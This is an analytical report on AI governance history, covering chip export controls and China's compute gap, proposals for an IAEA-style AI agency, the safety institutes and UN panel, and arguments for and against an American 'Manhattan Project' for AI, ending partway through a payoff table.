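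Even this output relied on foreign parts. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own HBM supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%. By then the memory shortage should be easing, and the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. They are weak because Huawei's manufacturer cannot obtain the best lithography machines, and China is unlikely to have its own before 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

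In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed, by contrast, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei's conduct since then makes this hard to believe. In September 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how Chinese developers have got more from scarce hardware, but it also found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies.

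### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images give a second, independent view of the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment, since AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, and found four. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They judged three of the buildings to be running, based on signs such as vapour above the cooling towers and blurred colours where fans were turning. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips would fill the racks, assuming four months between sale and use.

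By this estimate, Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to 81,000 H100s. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or very roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has also kept growing. In late November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) listed it at 1,475,000 H100s, which would reduce Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

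Comparing one pair of data centres is not enough to compare two countries' computing power. Cottier and Bye think that at least two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, which held only about 11% of the 910C chips sold. Huawei sites also contain none of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, those chips could easily add more computing power than all the chips Huawei produces in 2026.

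The evidence suggests the controls on manufacturing have worked better than the controls on finished chips. Traders can hide a crate of processors or route it through Singapore. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle because it is the size of a bus, ASML knows all its customers, and the buyer needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. But it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls explain, since the State Council was already complaining about high-end chips in 2017, five years before the main restrictions.

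### The case against the non-proliferation model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that nuclear technology is the wrong model for governing AI. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and denies it to those seeking weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get.

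On this view, AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large quantities. The dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States will not last either, especially when export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. And because AI is useful almost everywhere, the controls hurt ordinary business in a way that restrictions on plutonium do not. In an early example, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule appeared.

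According to the commentary, even one old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so keeping a state just short of the bomb achieves a great deal. AI has no comparable dividing line. A state without the best chips has somewhat weaker AI, and if open-weight models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most military, commercial and criminal purposes, the controls prevent little of what their supporters fear. The commentary recommends building instead on bodies that set common standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

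Supporters of the controls can accept much of this and reply that the controls only need to delay competitors. The NSCAI asked for a lead of two generations, not permanent denial, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Nuclear non-proliferation was never complete either. Even the AI Frontiers commentary accepts that export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and says the real policy question is how to use it.

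Supporters sometimes understate how hard it is to judge whether a delay of three or four years is worthwhile. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and gained little diplomatically from it. A delay would justify large sacrifices if AI is about to give whoever leads a lasting advantage, or if governments would use the time to make the technology safer or reach an agreement. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might create such an advantage but considers this unproven. If AI instead spreads like electricity, the lead will fade, and the United States will have encouraged China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

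## 2023: calls for an atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first chip controls. Until then, concern about catastrophic risks from AI had come mostly from a fairly small research community. In the spring of 2023, the heads of the leading companies began to voice the same concern in public, comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*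 (2023). The centre's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, as signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

The sentence was short enough for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign it. It gave no probability, date or remedy. It mentioned nuclear war only to convey how bad things could get, a comparison compatible with nearly any policy.

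OpenAI had proposed a remedy eight days earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could carry out inspections, require audits, test against safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

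Altman and his colleagues wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, and they judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore not have regulated any product OpenAI then sold. That is a reason for some suspicion, though a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little need to suggest international inspectors.

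António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea on 12 June. He told reporters that experts had declared AI a threat to humanity's existence "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", according to UNifeed's *UN / GUTERRES INFORMATION INTEGRITY* (2023). This was somewhat stronger than the May statement, which compared the two risks as priorities but did not say they were equally large. Guterres favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA but pointed out that only member states could create one. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also supported the idea, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023).

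### What the agency would do

Supporters have proposed five main tasks for such an agency: setting standards, inspecting developers, tracking compute, restricting dangerous work and sharing the benefits of AI. The IAEA does some version of each, but its legal powers are narrower than many proposals imply.

The IAEA's authority over standards would be the easiest part of the agency to copy. Under its Statute, which governments signed in 1956, the IAEA writes standards for protecting health, life and property. They bind its own operations and any project that uses material or equipment it has supplied. Otherwise they apply only where a government asks for them, so a country's regulator can choose whether to adopt them for an ordinary national power station. But an AI agency founded in 2023 would have had to test systems against a standard that nobody yet knew how to draft. Engineers can measure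 a dose of radiation and know roughly what it does to the body, whereas Altman and his colleagues themselves called the safety of superintelligence "an open research question".

Most people who cite the IAEA have its inspections in mind. Under the Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves handling it. Officials of the host state may accompany inspectors but not delay them. Inspectors must also keep confidential any industrial secrets they learn, a rule that AI companies would want in any new treaty.

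The agency gains these rights, including the power to inspect, only through a separate agreement with each state. Membership alone does not oblige a government to accept safeguards (IAEA, 2021). By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, of which 144 had also accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites.

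Most of these agreements exist because the NPT requires them of members without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has voluntarily offered the IAEA a list of facilities from which the agency chooses which to inspect. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the developers above the threshold would be those furthest ahead, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Inspection would therefore fall first on the two governments with the most to protect and the most power to refuse. The IAEA has never had compulsory access to states in that position. The INF Treaty and New START, under which two rivals inspected each other, are closer precedents.

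To track compute, an AI agency would need an equivalent of the records that IAEA inspectors audit. Altman and his colleagues thought that monitoring computing power and energy use "could go a long way" and made the idea more practicable. But a compute threshold would go out of date as algorithms improved, unlike the IAEA's alarm level for plutonium. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the figure in the American diffusion rule, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A limit still set at 10²⁶ would then be 27 times too high to catch it. The IAEA's 35-member board may add new substances to the Statute's list of fissionable materials by majority vote. An AI agency would need a similar power and would have to use it constantly, and each revision would determine which companies came under inspection.

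OpenAI's founders proposed the most extensive restrictions. Their agency would limit how widely a developer could deploy a system and set the level of security around it. They also suggested that governments, backed by such a body, might agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. The IAEA has comparable powers on paper, but only over projects it assists and arrangements whose parties have asked it to apply them. In those cases it can review a reactor's design before approving it, approve the method for reprocessing spent fuel, and require a state to deposit surplus fissile material with the agency to prevent a stockpile. The drafters of its 1956 statute expected the agency to hold a large stock of donated material and distribute it, a modest version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. In practice, states mostly bought reactors and fuel from one another. The agency cannot forbid a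 government to enrich uranium, even to a high level, as long as the government declares the material and lets inspectors measure it.

If the board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild, especially for a government that never depended on its help. The board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the members can suspend the state's privileges by a two-thirds vote.

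The agency's founders put the sharing of benefits first. Its main objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Any member can ask for help with a project. The board considers the project's feasibility, whether the country could get the money and equipment elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. This help is also part of the bargain in the NPT.

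OpenAI's founders wanted their agency to concentrate on existential risk and gave it no role in sharing AI's benefits. But in July 2023, Guterres called for a UN body that would help countries get the most from AI and lend expertise to governments that lacked it. Without such help, most states would be accepting inspections only to reduce a danger that others were creating. The help would also have to be more generous than what the IAEA offered in 1957, when few countries could build a reactor alone. Anyone can now download a capable open-weight model, so an AI agency would probably have to offer access to scarce compute.

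### Objections and replies

Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, and according to the agency's legal history, negotiating its Statute took just under three years. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, describe a final conference of more than a month at which all 82 participating states supported the text, which they thought remarkable for a subject so close to national security. Another nine months passed before enough states had ratified the Statute, and the board approved the first safeguards only in 1959. Had governments started in June 2023 and moved at the same speed, an AI agency would have opened in early 2027 and approved its first inspection arrangements in about 2029.

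Several authors in Hatz's review also note that the world had seen Hiroshima by then, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. This is fair, but even after Hiroshima, it took twelve years to establish the IAEA. The Baruch Plan had failed within eighteen months of the bombing, and the IAEA's mandate was far weaker than the one the plan had proposed.

Guterres himself explained why AI would be harder to control. In his speech to the Security Council's first debate on AI, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that powerful models were already available to the public and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, judged an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is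 hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

The usual reply is that inspectors should count chips rather than examine software. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided the parties concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance. Even then, an agency could do nothing about a model whose weights were already public. Sastry and colleagues, who favour control through compute, concede that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Counting chips would work best for the next generation of models, which developers have yet to train.

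Critics can also point to the IAEA's record on enforcement. Soon after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency found from its own measurements that North Korea also had undeclared nuclear material. It reported the case to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years later. In Iran, the attacks on nuclear sites in June 2025 stopped inspections completely, as Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the agency's board that September (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the agency had not regained full access (IAEA, 2025). In March 2026 it was dealing with the consequences of new military strikes (IAEA, 2026).

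Defenders can answer that the IAEA's role is to give warning, that its founders never meant it to punish anyone, and that the response depends on the great powers. It did give warning in the North Korean case, where its measurements revealed the deception. Whether warning is enough for AI depends on how much time it leaves to respond. North Korea's neighbours had thirteen years, but a government that learned of a forbidden training run might have only weeks before the developer finished it.

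The last difficulty Guterres named was the leading role of private companies, which he said had few parallels in other strategic technologies. McNamara adds that governments developed nuclear weapons and have kept tight control of them, while the American military now depends on civilian firms for much of its innovation. The experts who advised on arms control mostly worked on government programmes. Many of their counterparts in AI work for companies with large sums at stake, which may distort debates about safety.

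This may be the weakest of the objections. A treaty binds companies through national law, and IAEA inspectors already enter privately owned plants. Grossi, who heads the IAEA, also thinks it very important to work with companies. In RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a July interview, he said that AI needs a practical approach based on some common criteria, and that officials should seek minimum guarantees from the leading developers, much as his agency works with Rosatom. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, unlike the leading American AI companies, which are owned by shareholders. Although the proposals took his agency as their model, Grossi also said he was no great supporter of AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone to put it all "in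 one bag" and pretend to govern it.

Many of the writers Hatz reviews advise against copying any single institution and propose combining several. Guterres also named the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models. The ICAO sets standards and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines, but does not inspect the airlines itself. Other countries can close their airports to airlines from a state with poor supervision. The IPCC assesses published research and leaves policy to governments. Other proposals borrow from CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states jointly pay for research that none would fund alone.

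A combined scheme might have a scientific panel to judge the risks, common standards that national regulators enforce, and international inspectors for the few largest developers. This would fit AI better than the IAEA model alone. It would also let governments set up the easier parts and put off the inspections indefinitely, which is roughly what they have done.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

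Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They agreed to study the risks together and each develop policies in response, but did not set limits, appoint inspectors or create an agency.

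The declaration led to more summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The consensus among governments had weakened by the Paris summit in February 2025, where the organisers gave much more attention to investment and opportunity. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

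Britain and the United States also announced national AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. These institutes employ technical staff who test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They came closer than anything else created in 2023 to the inspectorate that OpenAI had proposed, but they had no right to enter companies and inspect them. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies, again with the companies' consent.

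Both institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included conducting voluntary tests for security risks, assessing foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation that officials considered burdensome for American companies. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An international network of the institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, also changed its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

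The mandate changed less than the name. Tests for biological and cyber risks had always been central to the work, and by late 2026 the British institute was still examining frontier models, some of them before release, and publishing results. But an institute meant to protect one country's security and industry is less likely to become the basis for an international inspectorate, because rival countries have little reason to trust its findings or let it in.

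### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Guterres appointed an advisory body in October 2023 to consider what the UN should do. In its final report of September 2024, the body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue rather than an agency. Its members thought that states might later need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. Governments endorsed the panel and the dialogue that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025.

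The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their main task is to summarize existing research in an annual report, along the lines of the IPCC. They may not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI, which most resemble the nuclear case.

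Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day discussion of how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Grossi's sceptical interview came out on the second day. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

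As late as 23 November 2026, weeks before leaving office, Guterres used a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to call on member states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He said humanity needed this oversight to keep control of the technology, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. His successor will be responsible for any such framework. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of successor critical for global AI governance. In September, one candidate called for AI to be regulated similarly to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls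 for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

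## 2024 and 2025: proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

From 2024 some Americans proposed that their government take charge of building frontier AI, before China did. An agency like the IAEA would instead have left the building to private companies and sent inspectors to watch them. The best-known case for a government project was *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on safety research at OpenAI until that spring. By September, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. He therefore had a financial stake in his forecasts.

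### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner estimated that developers were training leading models with about three times more compute each year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of compute about three times more effective each year. Together, these trends give roughly a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain in four years. In the previous four years, OpenAI had gone from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He called it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of that size would bring AGI by 2027. Companies could then run perhaps a hundred million copies of the system as AI researchers. He expected these copies to make a decade's progress in a year and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

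Aschenbrenner's next premise was that superintelligence would decide wars. In "IV. The Project", the essay about government in *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months might be decisive. One of his examples was a swarm of stealthy drones that destroys a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. Mutual assured destruction depends on the ability to strike back, so a state that expected to lose that ability would have good reason to panic. But he offered scenarios here rather than evidence, and the rest of his argument depends heavily on them.

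He then argued that companies could not protect what they were building. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because successful espionage usually stays secret. He thought that keeping out Chinese intelligence would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, secure government workplaces, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. He considered security alone a sufficient reason for a government project.

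The Manhattan Project's history partly undercuts this step of the argument, because Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to Moscow despite government security, remote sites and army censors. A state AI project would probably make theft slower and harder, but Aschenbrenner needed it to do more than that, since anyone who stole the model weights would have the finished system at once. In the 1940s, spies passed on drawings, and Soviet industry then had to spend years making plutonium.

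Aschenbrenner had two further reasons for wanting the state in charge. He thought no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, because one who did might be able to overthrow the government. Laws, courts and military custom have long restrained American generals, but the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also expected commercial rivals to race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a clear lead would have time to stop for three months if its safety tests looked worrying.

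From these premises he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he clearly thought the project necessary. He thought the government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with the developers and cloud providers, without literally nationalising them. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Congress had known almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

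He also borrowed from nuclear diplomacy. Close allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States had done under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would give up their own projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. This is the same bargain as the NPT, except that a single state or alliance would hold the privileged position.

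Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project depends on how fast AI develops. He expected a year in which the situation would change every week, and he accepted that ordinary regulation might be suitable if AI developed more slowly. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades can share his concerns about spies and chief executives and still see no need for a crash programme.

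By 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were doing much better than his political ones. The blogger Dubach checked them that May in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had formed no joint project, and export controls had loosened. The political forecasts could still come true, since some of his dates run to 2028 or later, but the gap so far counts against his assumption that Washington would take over once AI became impressive enough.

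### The Commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

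The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. Their proposal did not include a new laboratory like Los Alamos, a budget or a specific investment plan.

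The commissioners also gave very little evidence that the Chinese leadership had made AGI a national goal or was organising a project to reach it, although their case for racing was that China was already racing. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That may be true of history, but it isn't evidence of what China was doing in 2024. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

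The thin case for a race deserves more attention than it got, because the first Manhattan Project began with fear of a German bomb that turned out to be far off. Szilard and his colleagues had good reasons for that fear and no way to check it. The commission can hold hearings, take testimony and request information from federal agencies, so it could have been expected to present more evidence.

### What a national project could buy

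In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) tried to work out in detail what a national project would achieve, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission had done. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project. They assumed that the US government would start it, that it would combine private companies' computing resources, and that its spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak.

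The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo's peak was twice that share, or $244 billion, and Berg and Ho used the higher figure. They supposed that the government would spend it every year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 22 billion operations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. They then imagined one training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, in which the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. Working with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the result:

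$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They checked this against a second method, which extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and America's share of the world's AI chips. It gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two methods' results. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the first method would give about 6 × 10²⁸, half its original result.

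The project's electricity needs looked manageable. Because later chips use less power for the same work, the 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 gigawatts. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim equipment for the project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put national defence orders ahead of others.

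An earlier Epoch AI report had considered whether the industry could reach training runs of this size by the end of the decade. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could bring them forward by about two years. They attributed roughly one of those years to consolidation. Several companies were each buying their own chips, and pooling them would give the largest project four or five times as much compute without any extra purchases. The $244 billion was close to what the trend in Nvidia's sales already implied. So a large part of the gain comes from the government's power to make competitors share chips, and much less from its money.

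Two years' more compute would also not guarantee two years' progress. Berg and Ho noted that developers run smaller experiments before committing to a very large training run, and these take time whatever the budget. Orders on this scale would push up the price of chips. If a war over Taiwan persuaded Congress to act, it might also cut off the factories that make them.

### The Genesis Mission

The administration adopted the comparison before it had a corresponding programme. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge early in 2025 and described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". The phrase was a natural one for him, because his department descends from the wartime project through the Atomic Energy Commission and its national laboratories still design nuclear weapons.

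On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Members of the administration compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025). The goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

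Under the order, the Energy Department must build an American Science and Security Platform, a shared system linking the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents would propose and test hypotheses. Trump gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.

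Trump's order provided no money. It made the demonstration and the funding programmes "subject to available appropriations", so they depended on money Congress had approved or would approve. The Energy Department announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and then offered research teams $293 million, according to FedScoop. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, while proposing to cut the department's Office of Science by 13%. House appropriators left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

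In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was due to fall. Even if the agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's GDP. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

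The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists the mission's results at its first anniversary. The mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and its list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33. Partners had contributed AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion, and the Lux supercomputer had started running in less than a year. The $293 million offer drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In one project, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. In another, Brookhaven National Laboratory aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day.

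Nearly all of these figures measure inputs to the mission. One year is too short to judge whether American science will become twice as productive, and the department would first have to say how it measures productivity. The response from researchers shows demand, but scientists would probably have applied for almost any large new fund in a year of cuts elsewhere.

Despite the comparison, Genesis is a different kind of project from the one Aschenbrenner and the Commission described. Its purpose is to apply AI to science, and the order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Energy Department calls Lux an "SI supercomputer", but it uses "SI" to mean AI in general. Companies join as partners and keep their models and staff, and universities and students also take part. The energy secretary must report each year on publications and other results. Sensitive data is subject to security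 rules, but staff do not move to a secret site. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the project as a "high-conviction bet" that AI can speed up research and that the country can coordinate its institutions.

### Private spending and the Manhattan Project's cost

American companies were meanwhile spending far more than any government had proposed spending. For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. These plans total up to about $740 billion.

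| | Manhattan Project | Four companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the time | About $1.8 billion, nearly all over three years | Up to $740 billion in one year |
| Cost in 2026 prices | Roughly $40 billion | Up to $740 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% in the peak year | About 2.4% |

At about $2 billion a day, the four companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project in roughly three weeks. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the American economy is much larger than it was in 1944, so share of GDP is a fairer measure. Berg and Ho calculated that the project's peak share, 0.4% of GDP, is equivalent to $122 billion. The companies' $740 billion is about six times that.

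Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, all four companies build data centres for ordinary computing, and some of those data centres are abroad. But capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries and most running costs, which the Manhattan Project's total includes. The companies' AI spending would be below the wartime peak only if it were less than a sixth of the $740 billion, which seems very unlikely.

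The comparison weakens one common argument for a state project, that the government is needed to fund it. In 1942 only the government would pay for a uranium separation plant, because the product had no lawful buyer. Investors now pay for AI data centres because they expect customers. A government that took over would gain control of where the chips go, who sees the results and when to stop. It would have to value that control enough to disrupt an industry that is already raising the money.

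### The case against a crash programme

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the turn of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the case for it gets stronger. They start from the proposal's own assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to make sure that people could control the superintelligence, and a government that succeeded would have enough power to dispense with elections and courts.

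Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. The difference is easier to see with some invented scores, where a higher number is a better outcome for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
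|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

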